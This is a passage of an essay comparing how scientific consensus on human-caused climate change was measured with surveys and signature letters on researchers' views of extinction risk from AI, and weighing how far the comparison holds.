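People often cite the 97% figure for climate change, which researchers reached in several ways, as an example of scientific consensus. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of scientific papers on global climate change and found none that rejected the view that humans were causing warming. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman reported a survey of Earth scientists with 3,146 replies, a response rate of about 31%. Of those who answered, 82% said human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among the 77 specialists who published mostly on climate, 75 said so, or 97%.

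In 2013, John Cook and colleagues examined a larger sample of the literature, almost 12,000 abstracts. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming, and 97% of the rest attributed it to humans. Critics objected to leaving out the papers without a position. Cook's team replied, in effect, that scientists rarely restate what their field already accepts. When the team asked scientists to rate their own papers, the result was again 97%.

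Some of this evidence has the same weaknesses critics find in the AI surveys. The 77 specialists were fewer than the 162 researchers behind Tegmark's claim, and most of the scientists Doran and Zimmerman invited did not reply. But non-response could hardly have made a minority view look like 97% agreement. More importantly, different methods gave similar results, whereas the AI Impacts figures vary by 13 points within a single survey depending on the question.

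Agreement on climate also increased with expertise. People who study AI safety are more worried than other AI researchers, but this is harder to interpret because many chose the subject out of worry. Climate science may attract concerned people too, but most Earth scientists outside climate science agreed with the specialists, while AI researchers outside safety research are divided.

Signatures are as poor a guide to opinion on AI as they were on climate. The Oregon Petition, which opposed limits on greenhouse gases, collected more than 31,000 signatures from Americans who said they had a science degree, almost exactly as many as the pause letter. Few of them were climate scientists. If 31,000 signatures proved agreement about AI, they would also prove that scientists reject the case for cutting emissions.

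Researchers couldn't copy the climate studies directly for AI. Climate scientists were judging the cause of a change they could already see in temperature records, and they could test rival explanations such as the sun. AI researchers are being asked to predict an event with no precedent, so even the best-informed may not reach 97% agreement in time for it to matter. Agreement on the cause of warming also did not settle how quickly to cut emissions or who should pay. Similarly, even if AI researchers agreed that superintelligence could cause extinction, they could still disagree about whether to ban it.
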